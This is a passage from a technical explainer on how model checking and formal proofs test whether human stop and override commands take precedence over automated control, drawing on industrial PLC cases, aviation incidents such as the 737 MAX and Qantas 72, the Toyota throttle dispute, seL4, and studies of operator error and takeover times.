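
The simplest circuit that fits Pakonen's explanation has a signal that is 1 when ON is off or STOP is on. The memory resets only when this signal rises from 0 to 1. In normal use, the signal is 0 while ON is on and STOP is off, so it rises and resets the memory when ON switches off or STOP switches on. But the operator, alone or together with another system, can also give both commands at once.

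| Cycle | ON | STOP | Reset signal (not ON, or STOP) | Does the signal rise? | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | **1** |

In cycle 1, nothing is running, and the reset signal is already 1 because ON is off. In cycle 2, ON and STOP both switch on. ON sets the memory, and STOP keeps the reset signal at 1. In cycle 3, ON and STOP switch off together, and "not ON" keeps the signal at 1. The signal has never risen, so the memory stays set even though ON is off.

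In this circuit, pressing STOP again doesn't help, because the reset signal is already 1 while ON is off and another press can't make it rise. The operator would have to switch ON on and then off again to stop the function. The stop-dominant latch avoids this fault because it responds to the value of *stop* in each cycle, not to a change in it. The original logic had 29 function blocks and 4.3 × 10¹¹ reachable states, and a tester would have needed to switch off both inputs in the same cycle to find the problem.

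In another case, an operator loses the use of a command by giving it too early. A safety function uses a high set point while a temperature is high, and once the temperature is back to normal, the operator should be able to reset the function to the low set point. The model checker found a run in which the operator presses reset while the temperature is still high. When the temperature returns to normal, the early reset clears a signal that the logic needs to change the set point. The high set point then stays in force until the temperature falls further, to a low value. Pakonen notes that an early reset would be questionable, but that an operator under stress might try it.

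Operators can also get around a restriction by accident. One plant had three redundant subsystems, and the logic was supposed to let the operator disconnect only one at a time for maintenance. In the counterexample, the operator turns off one subsystem's switch and turns on the next one's in the same cycle. The logic never registers more than one active switch, yet all three subsystems end up disconnected. In a more recent case, a rapid series of back-and-forth commands leaves the logic permanently stuck. VTT looked for this kind of fault by requiring that a state in which the signal is off can be reached from every reachable state, which is similar to the requirement for closing the flood barrier.

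### A command that blocks itself

The stop logic in the Finnish example failed because it responded only to a change in a signal, whereas a pneumatic cylinder failed because a command stayed active for too long. Such cylinders use compressed air to move a piston that clamps, lifts or pushes parts in factories. In *Formal verification of an industrial UML-like model using mCRL2 (extended version)*, Stramaglia and Keiren (2022) checked the control logic of one designed by the software company Cordis, whose tool generates PLC code from state machines that engineers draw. They translated the state machines automatically into mCRL2 and checked 12 requirements, each in under five seconds.

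Eleven held. The false one required that a disabled cylinder with sufficient air pressure eventually become enabled, unless the controller accepts a new "conditioning" command, which makes the cylinder initialize itself again. The counterexample goes as follows:

- Cycle 1: the cylinder is disabled, has no air pressure and waits for conditioning.
- Cycle 2: the air pressure is now sufficient. A conditioning command arrives, the controller accepts it and the cylinder enters the conditioning procedure, which should work out where the piston is.
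- Cycle 3: the command is still active, so the procedure starts again from the beginning.
- Every later cycle is the same as cycle 3.

The cause is how the state machine chooses between transitions. The conditioning procedure is a set of smaller states nested inside a larger one. In cycle 3, a transition inside the procedure could move it forward, and another outside it could restart it. The machine makes only one transition per cycle, and the outermost one takes priority, so the procedure restarts. The outer transition stays possible while the command is active, and the controller removes the command only when the cylinder leaves its disabled state. The procedure therefore keeps restarting, and the cylinder never leaves that state.

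Stramaglia and Keiren loaded the generated PLC code into a debugger, gave it the same inputs and got the same endless loop. Removing the command after one cycle made the requirement hold, and Cordis adopted this change. The priority rule stayed. It is useful for stopping because an emergency stop triggers a transition out of the whole "enabled" state, which takes priority over any transition inside that state.

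One of the 11 requirements that held concerns this emergency stop, but it has an exception that matters a great deal for precedence. Once the controller accepts an emergency stop, the cylinder must eventually become disabled, *unless a new command arrives*:

□(emergency stop accepted → ◇(disabled ∨ new command))

The controller has room for only one command for the cylinder, so a new command overwrites the emergency stop, and the cylinder may not be disabled. Stramaglia and Keiren added the exception for this reason. Commands can come from other parts of the machine as well as from outside, so the automation could send the command that overwrites the stop. The verified property therefore leaves out the kind of conflict that a precedence property is meant to cover. Alice's developers used a queue to fix a similar weakness in its early software. A queue would not be enough here if the controller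 still processed a "move" command after the stop. The controller would have to refuse such commands until somebody released the stop.

The requirement also covers only the signal that reports whether the cylinder is enabled. A separate input determines whether an emergency stop also switches off the valves that move the piston.

### Local and manual control at CERN

Many plants let a technician take local control of a pump or valve, so that the central automation no longer decides when it runs. CERN builds its control systems from standard program blocks, one of which, OnOff, drives equipment such as valves, heaters and motors. Fernández Adiego and colleagues checked 52 requirements on this block, which had 600 lines of code and 60 inputs. Eleven failed, although CERN had tested the block well and used it in many installations. Four led to changes in the program, and the other seven came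 from incomplete or incorrect requirements.

One requirement concerned local control. If nobody has made a valid request to change the output, and no interlock is active, the output should keep its value. Let *quiet* be true when these conditions hold under local control, and let *on* be true while the equipment is switched on. For equipment that is off, the requirement is roughly:

□((quiet ∧ ¬on) → ○(quiet → ¬on))

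The property was false, and the model checker took 19 seconds to find a run in which the output switches on without a request. The researchers then generated a small program that fed the same inputs to the original code on a real PLC, and the fault appeared there too. This is a failure of persistence, because a technician who has taken local control and left a motor off would reasonably expect it to stay off.

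A later student project at CERN found more problems in the same block. In *Formal verification of UNICOS-CPC PLC Baseline Objects*, Dao reports that under local control, certain combinations of inputs and settings made the block command a valve to open and close at the same time. The same could happen while an interlock was active. The valve's response would then depend on its hardware.

Dao also worked on the part of the block that chooses between automatic, manual and local control. If several requests for different modes arrived together, the program ranked them, but the documentation did not mention the ranking, so engineers had nothing to check it against. Dao's new specification states which request takes precedence. Engineers can now discuss whether that ranking is right and then check that the code follows it. The check may take little computing time. For one requirement on this part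 of the block, CERN (2014) reduced the model to about 10¹⁰ possible states, and the model checker finished in half a second.

These studies do not prove that a manual command always overrides an automatic one. That might not be the right property to prove, since interlocks often have to override both. In CERN's accelerator protection system, for example, an operator can ask to switch between a mode with the particle beam on and one in which people may enter. The program grants the request only if the switch is safe. Fernández and colleagues checked when the program may release a key that lets people into the accelerator, and found that it left out some required conditions. The engineers corrected it before the system went into service.

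At the fusion reactor ITER, operators sometimes need to override the interlocks, for example during maintenance. Fernández, Darvas and colleagues, in *Applying model checking to critical PLC applications*, examined the PLC program that receives these commands. The operator's computer must send three different messages in the right order, and the PLC confirms each one. The designers chose this procedure because they assumed the network between the two gives no guarantees.

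The researchers began some checks with a requirement they knew was false: "It is impossible to successfully override a given function." The counterexample was a run in which an override succeeds. Starting this way helps guard against vacuous truth.

Other counterexamples showed possible faults. In some, the PLC carried out an override even though messages had arrived in the wrong order. In others, the operator asked to abort an override but the PLC completed it anyway, so the program followed the older of two conflicting human commands. When the researchers published this work, they had not yet modeled the checks in the operator's computer, and ITER's engineers still had to decide whether the counterexamples came from real faults, poor requirements or inaccuracies in the verification.

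## What do the proofs assume about the path from the switch to the machine?

ITER's engineers designed their override procedure for a network that might lose or reorder messages. Most proofs about human commands assume a more reliable override channel. Take the stop latch with a separate release signal, L′ = stop or (L and not release). It takes one line to prove that L′ is 1 whenever *stop* is 1, but a real machine will halt only if six other things are true:

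- The command arrives. If the wire from the button breaks, *stop* can stay 0 while somebody leans on the button.
- The arbiter is running. A crashed controller computes no new value of L, and its outputs may stay as they were.
- The arbiter's output is the only route to the actuator. A second controller on the same motor could turn it while L is 1.
- The automation cannot alter the arbiter or the command. A program that shares memory with the latch could overwrite L.
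- The timing matches the model. If someone taps the button between two reads, *stop* never becomes 1.
- The code matches the model. The programmer may have typed the start-dominant latch by mistake.

A model checker can't find these failures if the model leaves them out. Investigators have had to look for them after aircraft and car accidents.

### Two routes to the same tail

A Boeing 737 pilot can pitch the nose up or down in two ways. The control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. Thumb switches on the control wheel run an electric motor that tilts the whole horizontal stabilizer, the small wing that carries the elevators. The automation can also run this motor, a function called automatic trim.

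On earlier 737s, the column had a kind of precedence over this motor. If the pilot pulled back, a cutout switch interrupted any command to trim the nose down. With *pull* true while the column is back:

□(pull → ¬nose-down trim)

The 737 MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the airplane pitches. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trims the nose down when the wing meets the air at a high angle. This makes the column feel heavier as the pilot pulls. Because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling, Boeing designed the system to disable the cutout for a pulled column whenever MCAS was active, which made the formula above false.

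Two of these airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS, according to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). The pilots could still stop or reverse the motor with the thumb switches. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it trimmed the nose down again if the sensor still read high. Each command moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, regardless of its current position. If a pilot trimmed back only one degree after each command, three full commands would leave the stabilizer 4.5 degrees further nose-down. The FAA found that the crews could not counter repeated commands with the elevators alone.

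Several precedence properties are true of this design. The thumb switches control the trim motor while the pilot presses them, and the column controls the elevators. The formula for disconnecting the autopilot, □(disconnect → ¬ap), can also hold, but it doesn't help because MCAS operates only when the autopilot is off. Each formula covers one route to the tail, but the airplane's pitch depends on both.

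Boeing considered unintended MCAS commands in its hazard analysis. It reasoned that pilots could counter them with the elevators alone, according to findings reproduced by the aviation site AirInsight. It therefore rated the failure as "major", a category that did not require the more rigorous analyses that can identify single points of failure.

Pilots could also cut the power to the trim motor with switches on the center console. The crew of the Lion Air airplane's previous flight did so and landed safely. However, these switches also disable the pilots' electric trim, which leaves them with a hand wheel. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report on the second crash, the first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain it was not working.

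In the redesign, MCAS stays off if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it stops before the stabilizer can overpower the elevators. It still pauses while the pilot trims and may resume afterwards, so it doesn't satisfy no self-resumption. The limit on how far it can move the stabilizer in total makes resuming much less dangerous. Verifying that limit would require a model of the aerodynamics as well as the switches.

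The 737 MAX also had code that didn't match its specification. Boeing intended every airplane to display a message when the two sensors disagreed, but the delivered software displayed it only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. A proof about the specification would have covered a warning that most airlines' airplanes did not display.

### False data on Qantas flight 72

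On an Airbus A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the elevators. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when the computers suddenly pitched the nose down to 8.4 degrees below level, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, many because they weren't wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

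Three units on the aircraft measured the angle of attack, and the computers normally averaged the first two readings. If either of these differed significantly from the other two units' readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false reading, but one unit was sending repeated spikes. When a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers treated it as real and pitched the nose down.

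*A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008* reports that the aircraft responded normally about two seconds after the pilot pulled back on the stick. Nothing suggests that the pilot's signal failed to arrive or that the computers had stopped. The computers were acting on a false *danger* signal. A formula that gives the pilot precedence only when there is no danger, □((cmd ∧ ¬danger) → out = the pilot's command), could therefore have been true throughout the dive.

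Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested the system in the early 1990s without finding the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which it had changed an aircraft's path. A tester would have needed two spikes with almost exactly the right spacing. A model checker could have tried every spacing that the model's time steps allow if an engineer had made one unit's reading a free input and checked:

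□(the other two units read normal angles → ¬pitch-down command)

A model with one-second steps could have missed a problem that depends on a 1.2-second interval. Airbus later redesigned the calculation so that wrong data from any one unit does not affect it, according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

### A throttle and its safeguards in one task

In a car with an electronic throttle, a computer reads the accelerator pedal and decides how far to open the throttle. After many reports of Toyota cars accelerating unintentionally, the US road safety agency asked NASA to examine the electronics. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents.

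NASA described two ways the throttle could, in theory, open without leaving a diagnostic code. One was a particular pair of faults in the pedal's sensors that imitates a press. A throttle controller that correctly followed the pedal signal would then open the throttle even though nobody had pressed the pedal. The other was a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system failed to detect. NASA found no evidence of such a malfunction, but cautioned that this did not prove it was impossible.

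In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and ran many of the safeguards. The throttle could then stay open while those safeguards stopped working. A watchdog timer was meant to restart a stalled system, but Barr argued that it would miss this failure because another part of the software kept resetting it.

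A separate monitoring chip could still cut the throttle when the driver braked. But according to Barr, a driver who was already braking when the task died might first have to release the pedal completely. This would be the same kind of weakness as in the Finnish stop logic, which reacted to a change in a signal rather than to its value. Barr also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the processor's memory corrected such errors.

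Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash, but the jury found against the company. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. The verdict does not settle the engineering question, because a civil jury only decides what was more likely than not, and nobody had observed this failure in the car before it crashed. But NASA and Barr both considered a failure in the main processor that the monitoring might miss. A model that treats the throttle controller and its safeguards as separate components that never fail together excludes the failure the experts disagreed about.

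### Putting failures and delays into the model

Engineers can drop some of these assumptions by modeling component failures and message delays. Pakonen and Buzhinsky (2019), in *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking*, did this for a reactor protection system that they partly invented and partly based on a proposed US power station. The system has four identical divisions in separate buildings. In each division, one computer processes sensor readings, and another collects the results from all four divisions, votes on whether to shut down the reactor and takes commands from the operator.

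The researchers put a fault block on each connection that might fail. At any moment, the block can replace the real signal with an arbitrary value, like a free input in the middle of the override channel, and it may or may not mark the signal as faulty. To keep the model manageable, they modeled one healthy voting computer, because the divisions are identical, and allowed faults in only one other division, because Finnish rules require the system to tolerate any single failure.

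A delay block can delay a signal by one cycle, and chained blocks can delay it longer. The researchers checked 13 requirements with exact searches and with a bounded search of 20 steps. The bounded search skipped the requirements that certain outputs never get stuck. The exact search that included failures also skipped them for the slower of the two times.

| What the model includes | Exact search | Bounded search |
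|---|---|---|
| Neither failures nor delays | 3 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Failures | 7 to 38 seconds | 25,125 seconds |
| Delays | No result in 8 hours | 117 seconds |
| Failures and delays | No result in 8 hours | 138 seconds |

The exact search could handle failures, even though the model had 7.3 × 10³¹ reachable states without them. It could not handle delays, probably because the model has to store every signal in transit, and a six-cycle delay requires up to six copies of each signal. The bounded search could handle delays, but it covered only 20 steps.

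*Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2019) added two more systems, including a priority arbiter. The arbiter puts the protection system's orders ahead of those from a less critical system that can raise the control rods. Including a failure changed which properties were true. In a healthy system, at least two divisions must detect a problem before the reactor shuts down. If one division has failed, an alarm from a single healthy division can be enough, because the failed one may vote for shutdown too. But the failed division can't shut down the reactor by itself.

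In this model, if a control signal from the operator is marked as faulty, the logic replaces it with "false". That seems sensible for a reset command, since a broken wire should not cancel a shutdown. It would be wrong for a stop button, because the controller would treat a broken wire as an unpressed button. An engineer who proves □(stop → out = halt) has to check whether *stop* means the press itself or the signal after this replacement.

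These models count time in cycles, which works for a single controller. Controllers on a network run on separate clocks. BMW's researchers avoided this complication by having all their control units compute in lockstep. *Timed model checking of fault-tolerant nuclear I&C systems* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2020) uses continuous time instead of cycles. In its model, a sensor reading can take up to 50 milliseconds to reach the first computer, which runs every 50 milliseconds. The result can take another 150 milliseconds to cross the network to the voting computer, which also runs every 50 milliseconds. The worst-case delay is 50 + 50 + 150 + 50 = 300 milliseconds.

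The researchers wrote 28 properties with explicit deadlines. One required the shutdown command within 300 milliseconds of a sustained high pressure reading in any division, provided that the operator never requested a manual reset. This property was false because the vote needs more than one division's reading. The researchers report that it holds if all four divisions detect high pressure, but their exact method proved none of the 28 properties within an hour. That method refuted one property in the model without failures and settled none in the model with a failure. The bounded method refuted 18 in the model without failures and 22 in the model with a failure, but it could not prove that a deadline always holds. Response deadlines are therefore especially hard to prove across a network.

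*Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (Lee and Bae, 2025) models two controllers that pump water between two tanks. Four cycles of the plant produced 8 states when one controller ran both programs, and 37,419 when two controllers exchanged messages. The second case took almost ten minutes to check. Removing redundant work from the search can help limit this growth.

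Many of these states differed only in the order of steps that do not affect each other. If controllers A and B each update a variable of their own, the result is the same whichever goes first, so the checker needs to explore only one order. With this technique, called partial order reduction, the checker explored 179 states in 1.5 seconds. Even so, a model of a water-treatment plant with three controllers took almost eight minutes for nine cycles and exceeded the ten-minute limit for ten cycles. The physical plant adds to the checking time because water levels change continuously while the controllers compute.

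Pakonen and Buzhinsky's models leave out common-cause failures, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts. They note that including these failures would need other simplifications. Barr's theory about the Toyota throttle describes a failure of this kind.

### Proving that the automation cannot interfere

Fault blocks represent parts that break. An engineer can show that working automation can't change the latch by proving non-interference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for computer security in 1982. One party does not interfere with another if removing all of the first party's actions would never change what the second observes.

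For the stop latch, let h be any history of inputs, and let purge(h) be the same history without the automation's commands. Let L(h) be the latch's value at the end of h. Non-interference requires, for every h:

L(h) = L(purge(h))

The latch with a separate release signal, L′ = stop or (L and not release), has this property if only a person can send *stop* and *release*. Both histories start with the same L and contain the same human inputs, and nothing else affects the next value of L, so L is the same in both after every cycle.

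The simpler stop-dominant latch, L′ = stop or (L and not start), fails because the automation can clear L by sending *start* once the person releases the switch. If the automation never sends *start*, L stays 1.

Non-interference compares two runs, whereas the temporal formulas for precedence describe one run at a time. An ordinary model checker can still test non-interference if the engineer builds two copies of the latch into one model. Both copies receive the same human inputs, but their automation inputs can vary independently. The model checker then tests whether the two latches, L₁ and L₂, are always equal, written □(L₁ = L₂).

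The requirement on the actuator is weaker because the automation is supposed to control it most of the time. The actuator's output must be independent of the automation only while the override is in force. The comparison keeps the human inputs the same in both runs, so it does not cover an agent that influences the person. It also does not cover an agent that reaches the machine by a route outside the model.

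### A verified kernel on a helicopter

On a real computer, the arbiter and the automation may share a processor. Whether one can alter the other then depends on the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls access to memory and devices. seL4 is a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that this code meets its specification, and later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors. For the kernel itself, these proofs largely remove the need to assume that the code matches the model.

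Thomas Sewell and colleagues added an integrity proof in 2011. Programs on seL4 can use memory, devices and message channels only through capabilities, which are permissions that a program cannot forge. The system's designer draws up a policy that determines which programs may change what. Suppose program X runs and the system goes from state s to state s′. Simplified, the theorem states that for every memory location m:

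s(m) ≠ s′(m) → the policy allows X to change m

An engineer could put the automation and the arbiter in separate compartments, connect them only by a message channel, and give the motor's controls to the arbiter alone. Then the automation could send requests, but it could not overwrite L or command the motor directly. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues also proved a form of non-interference for seL4. Their proof covers the flow of information between compartments, except for leaks through timing.

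DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) on vehicles including Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers moved its mission software onto seL4 and separated the critical parts from less trusted ones, such as the camera software. Klein and colleagues described a 2017 flight in which the camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and the safety pilot on board did not touch the controls.

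The flight is good evidence that separation can contain an attack on a real aircraft, though it covers only the attacks the testers tried. It does not prove that a human command takes precedence, because even perfect isolation would not fix a start-dominant latch, in which start overrides stop when both are active.

The kernel's proofs also assume that the processor and memory work correctly, so a corrupted bit like the one in Barr's theory could invalidate the guarantee. They assume that some unverified startup and low-level code is correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor need separate hardware restrictions or trustworthy drivers. The designer can also write a policy that mistakenly gives the automation access to the motor, which would let it bypass the arbiter even though the theorem remains true.

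Integrity doesn't guarantee that the arbiter will run. If the automation has a higher scheduling priority and never pauses, it can use all the processor time without changing any of the arbiter's memory. The designer has to reserve processor time for the arbiter and show that it is enough to meet the stop's deadline.

### Cutting the power instead

A hard-wired emergency stop avoids most of these software assumptions. In a typical circuit, current flows through the closed contacts of the stop button and holds a power switch, called a contactor, closed. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart, and the contactor disconnects the motor. With *closed* true while the contactor is closed, the motor has power only if:

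power = closed ∧ automation's command

If *closed* is false, so is *power*, whatever the automation commands. A broken wire also stops the machine, because it interrupts the current that holds the contactor closed. Buzhinsky and Pakonen explain that in the reactor, by contrast, each operator signal has its own wire with a current of 4 to 20 milliamperes, so a current below 4 milliamperes reveals a fault. The controller's logic then determines the response.

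Hard wiring can also fail. A short circuit can bypass the button, or a contactor's contacts can weld together, and pressing the button then no longer cuts the power. Designers therefore often use two button circuits and two contactors in series, with a check that prevents a restart if one contactor has stuck. If each contactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stuck, the chance of both being stuck would be 1 in 100 million, but only if the failures were independent. The real risk would be much higher if a single overload could weld both.

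A hard-wired stop also suits only machines that are safe without power. On the 737 MAX, the console switches could stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer further, but they left it where MCAS had moved it.

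## What do the proofs assume about the person giving the command?

Even a hard-wired stop does nothing until somebody presses it, but most of the models treat the operator as a free input and leave out the decision to press it. Pakonen (2021), in *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking*, treats plant measurements the same way, so they "can have arbitrary values at each counterexample step".

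A proof of precedence then holds for every possible sequence of presses, but it does not show whether anyone will press the button when it matters. Suppose a cart is rolling toward a ledge, and an engineer wants to prove that it never goes over. With *stop* free, the model checker immediately finds a counterexample in which nobody presses. To get a proof, the engineer has to assume something about the person, for example that they press within k cycles of a warning:

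□(warning → (stop ∨ ○stop ∨ … ∨ ○ᵏstop))

If the cart can stop in the remaining distance, it stays off the ledge. The engineer has proved safety as well as precedence, but only for people who react in time. The air-taxi study similarly assumed that the pilot answers each warning one step later.

For some properties, assuming that the operator can do anything makes the check easier to pass, so it is not the cautious choice. To find signals that freeze, for example, VTT checks that from every reachable state, some run leads to a state in which the signal is off. This property holds even if the only way to unfreeze the signal is to press four buttons in an order nobody would think of.

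### Realistic operators and hidden faults

Pakonen's two newest examples, from a July 2026 conference paper on modeling operator behavior, both depend on how a person handles a command. In one, the operator orders a decrease, and a CLOSE output, presumably to a valve, should stay on until a measurement reaches a low limit. If the operator keeps the command on after that, the output starts switching on and off. The simplest rule with this fault is probably:

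CLOSE′ = command and not (limit and CLOSE)

While the command and the limit are both 1, this reduces to CLOSE′ = not CLOSE, so the output flips every cycle. A bounded search found the fault in the real model, which had 152 function blocks and 2.6 × 10⁶¹ reachable states. The analyst checked for oscillation only because a related problem had appeared in a research project. The check forbids the six-cycle sequence on, off, on, off, on, off, so an output that alternated between two cycles on and two cycles off would pass.

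In the other example, a much smaller logic with 34 blocks and 22 million states, rapid opposite commands leave the logic permanently stuck. An engineer could easily have assumed that operators release a command once it has done its job and don't switch rapidly back and forth. These assumptions describe a sensible operator, but they would have excluded both faults, and the proofs would have succeeded.

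If the model doesn't restrict the operator's actions, however, the model checker reports scenarios that engineers may dismiss. In one design, an operator turns a switch to disconnect a channel for maintenance, and a signal then prevents anyone from disconnecting the others. Pakonen found that, because the signal takes one cycle to arrive, turning several switches in the same cycle disconnects all those channels. Operators aren't supposed to do this, and it would be hard to do by hand even on purpose.

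A narrow assumption can sometimes remove the unlikely scenario without hiding the real fault. Pakonen describes a system with two control modes, A and B, that must never both be active. The analyst assumed only that the operator can't switch on both selections at the same instant. The model checker still found a violation:

1. The operator selects mode A and leaves the selection on.
2. A limit signal cancels mode A.
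3. The limit signal clears in the same cycle that the operator selects mode B, and both modes become active.

A slightly stronger assumption, that the two selections are never on together, would have hidden this fault too.

An analyst can also leave the inputs unconstrained and then try to rework each counterexample into a more likely one, as Pakonen did for the operator who resets a set point too early. This takes skill and doesn't always work. Pakonen reports that in 14 of VTT's 66 confirmed issues, the scenario required physically unlikely measurements, and the analyst could not find a more plausible version.

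People can also affect a machine without using its controls. Pakonen's collection includes a railway point, the movable section of track that sends a train one way or the other. The controller locks the point if it receives conflicting requests. In the counterexample, maintenance workers move the point by hand while the controller is offline. The controller restarts with the old position stored in memory and keeps the point locked after the conflict has ended. This failure would not appear in a model where the point moves only on command.

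In another case, the operator accidentally suppresses an alarm needed for a later decision. If the acknowledge button is already on when an alarm condition begins, the alarm does not appear, even after the button switches off. An operator who would have stopped the machine in response to the alarm might never press stop, and the precedence property would still be true.

### Pilots who mistake the mode

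Mode confusion occurs when pilots are wrong about which mode the automation is in, or know the mode but misunderstand what it does. They may then give the wrong command or fail to give one. Giving human commands precedence doesn't help when the command is wrong, because the machine will carry it out. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, in which 73% had accidentally selected a wrong mode and 61% agreed that some things about the automation still took them by surprise.

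The researchers came from the NASA-funded team that had verified the flight guidance requirements, and they used the same tools, NuSMV and PVS, to search for likely causes of confusion. They started with a statement that was probably false and collected the exceptions. To find every way into a mode, for example, they proved that each known way worked, then tried to prove that there were no others. When that proof failed, they added the ways they had missed and tried again until it succeeded.

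They did this for Roll mode, a default that pilots never select directly. They began with 19 known ways to enter the mode and ended with 21. None was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had not listed them all.

They used the same method to find out what each switch does. The flight director switch, for example, can affect the display of mode names as well as the guidance cues. If the names are off, pressing the switch turns them on. If they are already on, they stay on in any of these cases:

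- The cues on the pilot's own side were off before the press.
- The airplane is flying too fast.
- The autopilot is engaged.
- The cues on the other side are on.

Otherwise, the names go off. Pilots can see or hear the first three conditions but have to look at the other pilot's display to check the fourth. Joshi and colleagues call this a hidden mode, because the pilot may not have enough information to predict what the switch will do. They doubt that this one causes much confusion.

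Another theorem concerns whether pilots can tell the modes apart. For any two states s₁ and s₂ in which this side of the system is active:

modes(s₁) ≠ modes(s₂) → display(s₁) ≠ display(s₂)

The researchers proved the formula in PVS because it compares two states that may belong to unrelated runs, which NuSMV's temporal logic could not express. The hidden mode does not contradict the theorem, because it doesn't count the other side's cues as one of this side's modes. The result is useful, but it only guarantees that the displays differ. A busy pilot may overlook a small difference or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

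### Generating human errors

Engineers rarely include human failures in their models. In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) write that safety analysis has traditionally treated the operator only as a safeguard against other failures. They argue that people are considerably harder to model than machines or their surroundings. Many models of people use states that researchers can't measure directly, such as workload, trust and complacency, and workload has no commonly accepted formal definition.

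In *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, Bolton (2010) models human error without modeling the mind in detail. The analyst describes the correct way to do a task as a hierarchy of activities and actions. Software then adds errors and translates the result for a model checker, which searches it together with models of the device, its interface and its surroundings. Bolton generates errors in two ways. The first uses Erik Hollnagel's "phenotypes", which classify errors by their visible form, such as a skipped or repeated action. The second uses James Reason's work on attentional slips, in which a person knows the task but loses track of it and might leave out a step or do it at the wrong time.

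The number of possible combinations of errors grows quickly, so the analyst limits how many errors can occur in one run. If a task has ten actions in a fixed order and the only possible errors are skipped actions, there is 1 correct version, 10 versions with one skipped action and 45 with two. Allowing repeated or misplaced actions adds many more.

Bolton applied the method to a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, a car with cruise control, a radiation therapy machine and an aircraft on approach. In the driving example, the model checker found a violation even though the driver followed the task correctly. In the radiation example, the violation involved a generated error. Bolton also modeled a different way for the radiation machine to show that its beam is ready.

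Adding errors to a model of the operator's task is more realistic than treating the command as a free input, and more demanding than assuming a perfect operator. It can also show what happens if a person forgets to press stop. But it covers only departures from the task the analyst has written down. It doesn't cover a person who follows every step correctly and doesn't press stop because the machine seems to be working well. This method also doesn't estimate how likely each error is.

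### How long does a takeover take?

An engineer who assumes that a person responds within k cycles needs evidence for k. Much of it comes from experiments in which an automated car signals the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and measures takeover time from that signal to the driver's first deliberate input. Studies usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its range.

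| Measurement | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Average of the mean takeover times in an earlier review | 2.72 |
| Lowest and highest mean in that review | 0.69 and 19.79 |
| Average for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers | 1.14 |
| Lowest and highest manufacturer's mean | 0.83 and 3.10 |
| Time that studies recommend giving the driver | 5 to 15 |
| Average margin between takeover time and recommended time | 6.00 |

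The manufacturers' figures come from real cars, and may be lower because test drivers were watching the road. Takeover times are skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the average. Difficult situations also slow drivers down. In one experiment, young drivers without a distracting task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

BMW's model runs in 10-millisecond cycles, so 2.72 seconds is 272 cycles and 19.79 seconds is 1,979. BMW's researchers searched 70 cycles, or 0.7 seconds, so even if they had modeled a driver, most of their runs would have ended before the driver did anything. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 meters in 2.72 seconds and about 715 meters in 19.79 seconds.

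Drivers can take over quickly but badly. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds, and they often respond in two or three, but one study found that they were poorly aware of the traffic. Researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, braking abruptly may keep a driver further from a collision but make the takeover uncomfortable. The reviewers hypothesize that results first improve with more time and then get worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. This hypothesis still needs testing.

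All of these times are measured from a request. When the automation is wrong but detects no problem, it makes no request, and the person has to notice the danger without help. The 2.72 seconds does not include the time needed to notice, so using it for that case would be a mistake.

### An override that works some of the time

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models an override that may fail. A person and an automatic controller share a machine, and one of them controls it at each step. If the person tries to take over, the attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, which could reflect a slow interface or the design of the arbiter. If the automatic controller offers to hand over in the same step, the attempt always succeeds.

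The model calculates when an attempt is worthwhile. Let d be the future cost that the team would save if the person took over, and let h be the cost of the attempt, such as the effort of switching attention. The expected saving is p × d, so trying is better than doing nothing if:

d ≥ h/p

An offer from the automation makes the takeover certain but adds a cost, a. Without the offer, the team loses the saving with probability 1 − p, so the offer is worth making only if (1 − p) × d is greater than a. An attempt without an offer is therefore best when:

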